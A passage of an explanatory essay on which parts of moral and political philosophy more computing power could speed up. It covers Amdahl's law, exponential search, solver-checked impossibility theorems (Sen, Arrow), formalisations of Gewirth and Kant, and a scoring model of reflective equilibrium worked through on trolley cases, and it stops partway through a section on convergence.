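# Which parts of ethics more computing power would speed up, and which it would not

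## The question, and what limits a speed-up

Moral philosophy, or ethics, is the study of how people ought to live and treat one another. Political philosophy is the study of the rules and institutions they ought to live under. Both subjects move slowly. Philosophers invent cases, look for contradictions and argue in print for decades, while courts and parliaments work on many of the same questions by other means. Computers had little part in this until recently, but AI models can now write a passable moral argument in seconds. The question is how much of ethics would go faster, or come out better, if people had far more compute, meaning the calculation available for training or running AI systems.

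The answer matters because other fields may speed up before ethics does. AI that does research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, and new technology forces new decisions, such as who may build a new kind of weapon or whether a digital mind has any claim on us. Some of those decisions will be hard to undo. If AI sped up engineering tenfold and moral thinking hardly at all, hard choices would arrive ten times as often, with about a tenth as much thought available for each. Tomasik described an earlier version of this worry in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*: very powerful tools might arrive before society had figured out how to use them well. One remedy he suggested was to advance philosophical sophistication.

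Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, explained in an online exchange about AI safety why the speed-up might be uneven. Dai wrote that, in the past, the activities that gained first and most from computers were the ones people understood best in mathematical terms, such as chess, scientific computation and the search for proofs. We are far from understanding ethics that way. It is hard to say what we are doing when we try to figure out our values, or how we would recognise a correct answer. So Dai expected moral philosophy to be one of the last activities to benefit much.

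A researcher working on the control of AI systems replied that Dai probably overestimated the difference, and tentatively guessed that philosophical mistakes would do only modest harm over the next "subjective century" (a hundred years' worth of thinking, however few calendar years it takes). Clay and Ontiveros, writing in *Metaphilosophy*, are more optimistic still, and think that AI could do as much for philosophy as the invention of writing did and that philosophical progress will likely speed up significantly.

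One of Dai's two reasons to think AI can't help was that we don't understand how people do the work. That is no longer much of a reason, because researchers use AI heavily for writing even though nobody has a mathematical theory of how to write a good paper. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists sorted about 207,000 research sessions with the company's models by the kind of work involved. Writing and communication made up 32% of the sessions in the general-purpose Claude interface, compared with 16% of the time researchers spend on research, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Dai's other reason, that we might not recognise a correct answer, looks much stronger. Proofs are easy to check, unlike claims about living cells, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes mathematicians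 who have seen AI solve open problems and biologists who are still waiting for anything comparable.

### What the work consists of

"Ethics" covers too many activities for one answer to fit them all. Here are the main ones:

- Checking a moral view for contradictions means writing it out as a set of claims, perhaps with the help of formalisation (translation into a logical language that a computer can check), and looking for claims that cannot all be true.
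- Fitting principles to judgments means adjusting both until they hang together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.
- Tracing consequences means working out what an action would lead to, and for whom.
- Collecting moral intuitions means asking people for the judgments of right and wrong that they make without deriving them from a principle.
- Value articulation means putting into words what one cares about and why, which may also change what one cares about.
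- Arguing means producing reasons for and against a moral claim and judging which of them are any good.
- Deliberation means discussion in which people exchange reasons, and may change their views, before they decide.
- Learning from experience means living under a moral view for a while and noticing where it goes wrong.

Most of these mix work that a computer could take over with work that it couldn't, or at least couldn't speed up. This mixture makes the overall speed-up hard to guess, but computer scientists have a formula for calculating it.

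### Amdahl's law

In a parallel task, many workers can split the work and finish sooner. Ten thousand workers can test a principle against ten thousand imaginary cases in about the time one worker needs for one case. Other tasks contain serial steps, which must wait for an earlier step or take a fixed time. More workers can't shorten an hour-long interview or the thirty days' notice that a law may require before a vote.

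Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, presented an argument in 1967 about what such steps do to the speed of the whole. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes. If the job originally takes one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, while the improved part takes p/s instead of p. The new total is therefore (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the original time, 1, by this total gives S.

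If AI can speed up 90% of a job, then p = 0.9. Making that part ten times faster makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster. Making it a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up to about 9.2 times, and a thousand times faster raises it to about 9.9. The overall speed-up can't exceed 10 times, even if the improved part takes no time, because the other tenth of the job still takes as long as before.

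The same reasoning works for a job with several stages. Dividing each stage's share of the time by its speed-up and adding the results gives the new total time as a fraction of the old. Suppose an ethics commission spends half its time reading and drafting, a fifth checking its reasoning, and three tenths in meetings. AI makes the reading and drafting twenty times faster and the checking five times faster, but doesn't change the meetings. The new total is 0.025 + 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.365 of the old time, so the commission works about 2.7 times faster. Meetings now take up 82% of its time, up from 30%. Even if reading and drafting took no time at all, the overall speed-up would rise only from 2.7 to 2.9, so to go much faster the commission would have to spend less time in meetings.

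The argument so far assumes that the job stays the same size, which is questionable. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines tend to take on bigger problems. The commission could keep its old timetable and examine a thousand times as many cases. More computing power can therefore make work more thorough where it can't make it faster, and for ethics that may well be more useful, provided people learn something from the extra cases.

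The same limit applies to real research. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time. If data gathering kept its present pace and everything else became instant, research would go only about 3.5 times faster. This is a pessimistic case, since computers can do some data gathering, such as collecting material online. The report also models how much AI could raise research output in statistics and computer science, two fields with little physical work. Output roughly doubles with current abilities, and increases at most fifteen- or sixteenfold if AI takes over every non-physical step. These are scenarios built on assumptions, not forecasts. For comparison, a sixteenfold ceiling under Amdahl's law would mean that about 6% of the work never speeds up.

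The bottleneck also seems to be moving in practice. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), part of a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that those who saved time overall by using AI estimated the saving at just under seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages like physical experiments and data collection.

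This evidence is decent but has some weaknesses. Hall notes that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. The answers are also people's impressions of their own work. And Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. Still, a growing number of untested ideas is what we would expect if AI made ideas easier to produce but no easier to test.

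Ethics probably shares the trouble with checking, but it may not share the trouble with physical experiments. Philosophers don't run wet labs, and some people would say philosophy needs no experiments at all.

### When more compute buys very little

Amdahl's law concerns the part of a job that computers leave alone. Sometimes the part they do take over resists them as well.

A person who is unsure about n moral claims, and could accept or reject each one, can choose among 2ⁿ combinations. Each further claim doubles the count, so ten claims give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million and thirty about a billion. A computer that looks for the best combination by trying them all is doing an exponential search.

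Each added claim doubles the number of combinations to test. A machine that tests a billion combinations a second gets through thirty claims in about a second, but sixty claims would take it roughly 37 years. A machine a thousand times faster would get through sixty claims in about two weeks, but seventy would again take about 37 years. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore lets the machine handle only ten more claims in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. A millionfold increase adds about twenty.

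A problem is intractable if the computation it needs grows so fast with its size that large cases cannot be solved exactly. Not every question about moral views is intractable, and even those that are can be easier in practice than this growth suggests. If a program finds early that two claims conflict, it can discard every position that contains both without checking each one. It can also accept a good answer instead of the best one. These gains come from better methods or from asking for less, whereas running the same search on more machines helps very little.

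### Four limits

Four limits recur in the tasks above: calculation, human time, the lack of a verifier, and the need for consent. They are worth distinguishing because what eases one often does nothing for another.

Calculation is the limit that more computing power relieves directly. If a forecast is rough because its model is coarse, a bigger computer can run a finer model. Even then, the gains can be very small, as the seventy claims show.

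People still have to read, think and talk, and they do these things at about the speed they always have. Suppose an AI system drafts a thousand moral arguments overnight and each takes ten minutes to read with care. One reader then needs about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Sharing the arguments among more readers would help, but not for somebody who has to make up their own mind. People are still very much involved in science, too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise.

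A verifier is any person, program or procedure that judges whether an answer or argument is good. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes how researchers in mathematics and program search have used computers as verifiers to improve bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so researchers have it generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and provides only part of the information researchers want.

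Checking AI output already takes up a good deal of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. He told Gamble that he doesn't expect this need for checking to vanish as models improve. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) ranks validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest of the urgent questions that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

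Ethical claims seem harder to test than biological ones. A biologist who lacks a quick test usually has a slow one, but it is unclear what slow test there could be for the claim that eating animals is wrong even if they lived well. People disagree about the claim and about what would count as settling it. Without a way to check answers, extra compute mostly produces more candidates. Choosing the best of a million arguments works well only if the judge can tell good ones from bad. Otherwise it is no better than picking one at random, and it may be worse if the judge is swayed by eloquence.

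Consent can still limit a speed-up when the other three limits are gone. Suppose a town must decide whether to close its only hospital, and a computer could predict every resident's vote perfectly. Computing power can help the residents understand what they are voting on, but the town would still have to hold the vote. Predicting that people would agree to something is not the same as their agreeing to it, and for decisions that bind people, many of us think the agreement is part of what makes the decision legitimate.

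## Checking moral views for contradictions

More computing power helps ethics most clearly in checking for contradictions, because a program can often determine whether a moral view contradicts itself. People who disagree about whether the view is true can still agree on that result. Contradictions matter because anyone who tries to follow contradictory principles may eventually face a case where they can't follow them all.

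Someone first states the principles in ordinary language and then translates them into formal logic. A program called a satisfiability solver takes a list of yes-or-no questions and a list of conditions on the answers, and searches for answers that meet every condition. If it finds some, they form a model, which is an example of a situation in which all the principles hold at once. If there are none, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and some solvers also write a proof that a second program can check.

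### A small example

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a little personal freedom can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people whom philosophers usually call Prude and Lewd. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads the book (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than leave it to Lewd, so Prude's ranking from best to worst is c, a, b. Lewd would most enjoy watching Prude read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd's ranking is a, b, c.

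Now suppose we want a ranking for the two of them together. The solver needs three questions. Does society rank a above b? Does it rank b above c? Does it rank c above a? To keep things small, assume there are no ties, so that "no" means the reverse ranking. There are four conditions:

1. Unanimity: the first answer must be yes, because both people prefer a to b.
2. Lewd's freedom: the second must be yes, because it is Lewd's own business whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd prefers b to c.
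3. Prude's freedom: the third must be yes, for the same reason, because Prude prefers c to a.
4. A best outcome: the answers can't all be yes, because the ranking would then go round in a circle, with something above every outcome.

Three questions have eight possible combinations of answers. The first three conditions leave only yes, yes, yes, and the fourth rules that out. A rule for combining preferences has to cope with whatever preferences people happen to have, so one case like this is enough to sink it. (The two freedoms might instead concern four separate outcomes, and then the circle has four steps.)

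If we remove any one of the conditions, the solver finds an answer again:

| Condition removed | Society's ranking, best first | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | b, c, a | Lewd reading ranks above Prude reading, though both people prefer the opposite |
| Lewd's freedom | c, a, b | Nobody reads the book, though Lewd wants to |
| Prude's freedom | a, b, c | Prude reads a book that Prude would rather leave alone |
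| A best outcome | None, only a circle | Whatever society picks, it ranks something else higher |

As far as logic is concerned, these four ways out are equally good.

### From one theorem to a search for theorems

You can solve Sen's case by hand, but others are much bigger. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet all three of the following conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, society must too. Second, society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose ranking always becomes society's.

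With two voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 36 combinations. A rule picks one of six social rankings for each combination, which makes 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. A computer that tested a billion rules a second would need more than 300 billion years to test them all.

Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*, encoded this case as 35,973 yes-or-no questions and 106,354 conditions. An off-the-shelf solver confirmed in less than a second that no set of answers meets all the conditions. As soon as a few answers broke a condition, the solver could discard every rule that included those answers.

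The solver's result covers only two voters and three options. Tang and Lin proved the rest by hand. They showed that a rule that worked for more voters or more options would yield one that worked with one fewer voter or option. Repeating this step leads back to the small case, where the solver's result rules out such a rule.

Tang and Lin also had the computer list every rule in the small case that meets the second of Arrow's conditions, without requiring the others. It found 94, few enough to look through. Two were dictatorships, two were reverse dictatorships in which society always ranks things the opposite way from one voter, and the other 90 could each produce at most two different social rankings. From this pattern they guessed a new theorem, proved it, and showed that it implies Arrow's. Two other theorems they found with the computer's help turned out to follow immediately from known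 results.

Writing a new proof by hand for every theorem is slow. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) avoided this by proving once that, for principles of a certain logical form, a contradiction in a small case carries over to all larger ones. A computer could then search small cases for contradictions.

Geist and Endriss studied how to rank sets of possible outcomes when you don't know the probabilities. For example, would you rather have second prize for certain, or a ticket that wins either first or third prize? They took 20 principles from the literature, which make about a million combinations, and tested them with up to eight prizes, nearly 8.5 million problems in all. At a second each, that would have taken about 100 days. They finished in about a day on one processor core by skipping every combination whose answer followed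 from one they already had. They found 312,432 contradictory combinations, which reduce to 84 theorems in which removing any one principle removes the contradiction.

One of the 84 concerns four principles that a paper published in 2000 had treated as compatible. Call the prizes A, B, C and D, from best to worst. The principles are:

- With three prizes, the middle one for certain is better than a ticket for either the best or the worst.
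- A ticket for one of two prizes is better than the worse prize for certain.
- A ticket for "A or D" is better than one for "B or D", and likewise for any other three prizes.
- If one ticket is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse the order.

All of these sound reasonable, at least for a cautious person, but together they lead to a contradiction. B is better than "A or C", so if we add D to both, "B or D" is at least as good as "A, C or D". "C or D" is better than D, so if we add A to both, "A, C or D" is at least as good as "A or D". Since "A or D" is better than "B or D", "A, C or D" is also better than "B or D", which contradicts the first result.

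A 2003 correction to the 2000 paper didn't establish that the four principles contradict each other. If specialists can make mistakes about four short, precise principles, ordinary moral views probably contain plenty of contradictions that nobody has noticed, since those views include many more principles and much vaguer ones.

Each extra principle doubles the number of combinations, which limits how far more compute could extend the search. If the running time doubled too, a thousand cores could handle 30 principles in about a day, but 50 principles would need about a billion cores to finish in the same time. The number of prizes also limits the search, because each new prize roughly doubles the number of sets to rank, and the solvers ran out of memory beyond eight prizes.

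### Checking a philosopher's argument

Voting rules are easy to turn into yes-or-no questions, but philosophers' arguments are harder because they depend on words like "ought", "necessarily" and "I". Researchers check these arguments with a program called a proof assistant. A person writes the argument in a formal language, and the program checks each step and tries to fill in the gaps.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used a proof assistant called Isabelle on an argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive rights from the bare fact that people act. In outline:

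1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. So I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere.
6. The same reasoning holds for everyone who acts, so everyone who acts has this right.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. With some repairs to the argument, it does. The proof assistant Isabelle can verify the whole proof on a laptop in under a second. A model finder (a program that looks for situations in which the premises are all true) confirmed that the premises don't contradict each other. The situation it found contains only one individual, which is enough to show consistency but is an unusual case for a theory of rights.

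To repair Gewirth's argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add missing premises about what follows from something's being good and about what counts as interference. They also had to replace Kant's principle that "ought implies can" with "ought implies *ought to* can", meaning that if something ought to happen, then it ought to be possible. The conclusion is necessary only in a sense defined by the philosopher David Kaplan, in which "I am here now" is necessary because it is true whenever anyone says it.

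The proof doesn't settle whether Gewirth is right. One of the added premises is, roughly, that if I necessarily regard something as good, then it ought to come about where possible. A sceptic might agree that she would be a fool not to pursue her own freedom, but ask why that gives anyone else a duty. The formal version doesn't specify whose duty the "ought" is, so within a few lines a reason for me becomes a demand on everybody. Checking the proof in Isabelle is useful because it shows the sceptic which lines to dispute. Whether her objection succeeds is still a philosophical question.

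*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) turned this approach into a general method called LogiKEy. It has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and concrete cases. The user tests the theory on the cases and, if the results look wrong, can revise the theory or even the logic.

The logic may need revising because it can derive a contradiction from sensible rules. Suppose you ought to keep a promise. If you keep it, you ought not to apologise, and if you break it, you ought to apologise. You break it. One natural way to write this in the simplest logic of obligation implies both that you ought to apologise and that you ought not to. The fault lies in the logic, though a careless user would conclude that the rules contradict each other. LogiKEy therefore includes logics that handle such cases.

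LogiKEy gets that flexibility from an underlying language so expressive that no program can settle every question in it, however much compute it has. Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often wasn't a problem in the case studies.

### Choosing the translation

The way a moral view is translated into logic can determine whether it passes the check, as *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) shows. The paper formalises Kant's rule that you should act only on a principle that you could also will as a universal law. It represents a principle of action, which Kant called a maxim, as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal. An example is "When short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get easy money."

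Before writing any code, Singh had to decide what Kant meant. On one reading, a maxim fails if the act would become impossible once everybody adopted the maxim. This rules out false promises to repay a loan, because lenders would stop lending, but it doesn't rule out killing, which stays possible however many people do it. Singh chose a reading by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, on which a maxim fails if everybody adopting it would defeat its goal.

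Singh then made a small discovery with Isabelle's help. Kant's rule becomes contradictory if it covers maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh, who says the literature doesn't discuss this problem, excluded such maxims.

The finished system can prove that lying is wrong and joking is permissible, given a definition of each and the assumption that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. It can also prove that lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim is permissible. Singh supplied several assumptions from Korsgaard's defence of this lie, but notes in the code that the proof doesn't use the common-sense ones, so the system reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without the reasoning that was supposed to support it.

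Singh also wrote eight tests of how faithful a formalisation is to Kant, such as whether obligations ever contradict each other. Singh's version passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the plain logic passes none. Singh checked the system against these tests while building it, so its passing them is weaker evidence of faithfulness than if the tests had been kept separate.

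A bigger problem is that somebody has to state the maxim, and choosing the wording takes much of the moral thinking. A man's plan to lie for money "when my name is John Doe" passes the test, because if everyone adopted it, there would be only a few more liars. Critics of Kant worry that "when I am a man, I will marry a man" fails, since the human race would die out if all men acted on it. Kantians reply that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves, which passes.

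In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) propose automating more of the work of translating arguments into formal logic. Their method searches for formal versions that make an argument valid, then selects those in which the argument still supports or attacks the other arguments it should. Language models could probably now draft dozens of candidates in minutes. However, a search that rewards validity may produce a valid version of a bad argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also concede that no mechanical test can show that a formal definition matches a concept that people hold only vaguely.

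The best available test of whether a formal version of a view is adequate is to ask someone who holds the view. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020) used this test in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, which formalizes a theory of how the law balances competing values. Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher, had invented the theory, so he could judge the formal version. Singh's formal version of Kant's ethics can't be tested this way, because Kant is dead.

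### Fast proofs and interesting ones

Finding proofs no longer looks like much of an obstacle. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open mathematical problems. The average result took about three hours of computing. At that rate, all 337 would take about six weeks if the system worked on them one at a time, and not much more than an afternoon if it worked on them all at once.

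Impossibility proofs in ethics are usually far easier than this. Weinberg, who edits a news site for philosophers, thinks some philosophical problems can be solved in the same way, such as whether a principle is compatible with a judgment, whether an argument is valid, and what a belief implies. Weinberg argues that future AI will quite likely answer such questions, including ones with too many variables for a human mind to track.

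People will still have to make sense of the answers. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the OpenAI manuscripts impossible to read without help from AI, and a group of mathematicians who advise the company called the release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion. You might reasonably trust a checked proof that your moral principles conflict without following it, as you trust a calculator, but you would need to understand the conflict to know what to do about it.

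Some theorems are more worth having than others. In 2026 a blogger asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in moral philosophy, in three sessions with different guidance. One session was on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had proved that every theory in this field, within certain broad limits, has at least one counterintuitive implication. Claude first proved that being unsure which theory is right doesn't avoid this problem. The blogger found the idea somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious.

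The second proof concerned views that give weight both to total welfare and to the people with the most severe complaints. Claude argued that such a view either ranks some outcomes in a circle or reduces to a single scale. The blogger judged this uninteresting because the result followed from the definition of minimising complaints alone and didn't depend on the part about welfare. The third proof was that no AI agent can satisfy five reasonable-sounding rules of good behaviour at once. The blogger found this uninteresting too, because it is a trivial special case of Sen's theorem about Prude and Lewd.

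Claude pointed out the weaknesses of the second and third proofs without prompting. A commenter found that the first proof introduced an axiom and never used it, and that one of its supposedly formal axioms contained an "e.g.".

This was a quick trial, and the blogger hadn't checked the proofs carefully. The commenter also suspected that Claude had no extra thinking time. I would not be surprised if a stronger model did much better, especially after OpenAI's release. But the blogger's main complaint was that the proofs taught us little, and producing more of them wouldn't fix that.

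Some of Geist and Endriss's 84 theorems were already known, and others followed from known ones. One showed only that you can't both prefer and avoid uncertainty. Computers can do part of the work of sorting such theorems, because whether one theorem follows from another is a question of logic. It is harder to automate the judgment of whether a particular combination of principles is worth caring about. Geist and Endriss dismissed one new theorem because it assumed that adding a better prize to a set improves the set, but not that adding a worse prize makes it worse, and nobody would reasonably accept the first assumption without the second.

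### Language models without a solver

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, August 2026) suggests some caution about skipping the formal work and asking a chatbot whether a moral view is consistent. The researchers gave four moral dilemmas to three fairly small language models. For each dilemma, they wrote three versions of the question in terms of duty, three in terms of consequences and three in terms of character. AI agents and human annotators then translated the answers into logic, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers within the same ethical framework.

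The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from one dilemma, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead. When the question was phrased in terms of duty, seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs did, or about 18%.

Even some of those 19 are debatable. In one pair, the first answer made the morality of the lie depend on motives and consequences, while the second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm and on the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict, but both answers could easily be true. The versions of a question also favored different answers. One stressed that the lie breaks a duty, and another stressed that telling the truth would be rigid and harmful. So the study is modest evidence of inconsistency, and the models it tested were far weaker than the best ones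 available in late 2026.

Giving consistent answers is also a different skill from spotting contradictions in somebody else's view, but a checker whose verdict may change with the wording of the question is a poor substitute for a solver. Suppose a language model compares principles two at a time and is right 95% of the time. A view with 50 principles has 1,225 pairs, so the model would make about 60 mistakes. It could also miss a contradiction like Sen's, in which any three of the four conditions are compatible but all four together are not.

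It makes more sense to let the language model translate the moral view and the solver check it for contradictions. The translation may still be wrong, but several models can translate the same view independently, and the person who holds it can check where the translations differ.

### Deciding what to give up

Once a solver has proved that some principles conflict, anyone who holds them has to give up at least one. A computer can list the smallest sets of principles whose removal would restore consistency, with a model for each, as in the table for Prude and Lewd. A view with many principles may have a great many such sets, and finding the best one can be intractable.

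We also have to define "best". We could give every principle a weight and have the computer find the consistent view that sacrifices the least weight. But a committed liberal would give a high weight to the freedom to choose one's own reading, while many economists would rather keep unanimity. The same solver could give each a consistent view, but both would probably want to look at the result before accepting it, since people sometimes learn how much they care about a principle only when they see what life would be like without it. Restoring consistency therefore requires going back and forth between principles and judgments, and the solver can't supply the judgments.

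## Fitting principles and judgments together

Most moral philosophers work by going back and forth between principles and judgments. If your principle forbids all lies but you are sure you should lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, you can change either the principle or your judgment about the case. You then test the result on other cases until your principles and judgments all fit together. This state is called reflective equilibrium, and trying to reach it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

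The idea comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was writing about logic. In a 1955 passage quoted in *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023), Goodman argues that our rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept justify each other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but called the circle virtuous.

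John Rawls named the method and made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted people to start from considered judgments, which they make when they are informed, calm and confident and have nothing to gain from the answer. In a "narrow" equilibrium, you find principles that match these judgments, with minor adjustments. Rawls preferred a "wide" equilibrium, in which you consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, and are willing to change any of your views. He doubted that anyone could ever reach it.

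The instruction to consider every principle is too vague for a computer to follow, because it leaves open questions such as how simple the principles should be and how bad it is to abandon a judgment. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answered such questions with numbers in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

### The method as a calculation

Their model begins with a sentence pool, which contains every sentence relevant to a topic and the negation of each. It also takes as given which sentences follow from others.

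A person's commitments are the sentences from the pool that they accept. They may have no view on some sentences. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways. A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, called its principles, but it must be fully consistent, which a solver could check.

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

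- Account is how well the theory fits the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on.
- Systematicity is how much the theory gets out of how few principles.
- Faithfulness is how well the starting judgments survive. There is a penalty of 1 for each one that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

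If N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations, the formulas are:

Account: A = 1 − (account penalties / N)²

Systematicity: S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences implied)²

Faithfulness: F = 1 − (faithfulness penalties / N)²

The sentences implied include the principles themselves, and an empty theory gets a systematicity of 0. Because of the squares, a small misfit costs little and a large one costs a lot. The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

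Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The three weights add up to 1.

The program then alternates between two steps. First it holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. Then it holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. It keeps its current choice if nothing scores better, breaks other ties at random, and stops when neither step changes anything.

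The program always stops. Every change raises Z, so it can never return to an earlier combination, and there are only finitely many combinations. But it may stop too early, at a point where changing only the theory or only the commitments wouldn't raise Z, but changing both at once would.

The model therefore has a stricter standard for success, called full equilibrium. It requires that no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z, and that the commitments are exactly the sentences that the theory implies. Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random starting points on an example with seven sentences. The program found the highest possible Z in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those runs ended in a full equilibrium.

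### The trolley, worked out

A smaller example appears in Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*. It has four sentences:

- Judge: Even to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a judge may not frame an innocent person and get that person executed.
- Switch: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- Bridge: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
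- Principle: You must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Principle implies that Judge and Bridge are true and Switch is false. Suppose someone starts by accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge, with no view on Principle. Suppose also that the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

In the first step, the program picks Principle as the whole theory. The theory contradicts Switch, which adds a penalty of 1, and the person hasn't yet accepted Principle itself, which adds 0.3. So account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. The other two measures are at their maximum, and Z is about 0.942.

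In the second step, the program revises the commitments. It adds Principle and replaces Switch with its negation. Account rises to 1. One of the starting judgments is now reversed, so faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. The score is

Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.99375

Nothing scores higher, so this is a full equilibrium, and the bystander may not divert the trolley. (The sentences come from a reconstruction of a 2008 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who reached the same conclusion.)

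What if the person would rather keep all three judgments? No single sentence in the pool implies them all, so the theory has to list them as three separate principles. Together they imply that Principle is false, and the person can accept that too. Account and faithfulness are then both 1, but systematicity is only 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75, so

Z = 0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9125

A third option is to adopt Principle and still believe Switch. This does not lower systematicity or faithfulness, but account falls to 0.9375. The table shows how the three options score under different weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

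| Option | Z at 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Z at 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | Z at 0.10, 0.35, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up Switch | **0.9938** | 0.9725 | 0.9656 |
| Keep all three judgments | 0.9125 | **0.9750** | 0.9125 |
| Live with the contradiction | 0.9656 | 0.9713 | **0.9938** |

Each option falls short on only one measure, and the one whose shortfall matters least under the chosen weights wins. If every combination of weights were equally likely, giving up Switch and living with the contradiction would each win four times in nine, and keeping everything would win once in nine. When living with the contradiction wins, there is no equilibrium to find, because the best-scoring combination is inconsistent.

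The result can also depend on how the person states their view. Suppose they start with a fourth judgment, that Principle is false. This already follows from Switch, so it adds nothing logically. Yet with the original weights, the program ends up with Switch as its only principle. The result keeps the judgment that Principle is false, but includes no judgment on framing innocent people or pushing men off bridges. Giving up Switch would score exactly as well (0.975), but the program never reaches that result, because Principle now contradicts two of the starting judgments and so scores worse as a theory in the first step.

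Surely nobody should become agnostic about whether it is wrong to frame innocent people just to have a tidier theory. This result comes partly from a flaw that Freivogel points out in the measure of systematicity, which gives the highest score to any theory with one principle, however little it implies. A better measure might avoid the result, but we know that the measure needs fixing only because we already think it is wrong to frame innocent people.

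### How often different starting points lead to agreement

Philosophers have long worried that reflective equilibrium will lead different people to different conclusions. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical links among seven sentences, using two random starting points for each set, for a total of 26,000 runs.

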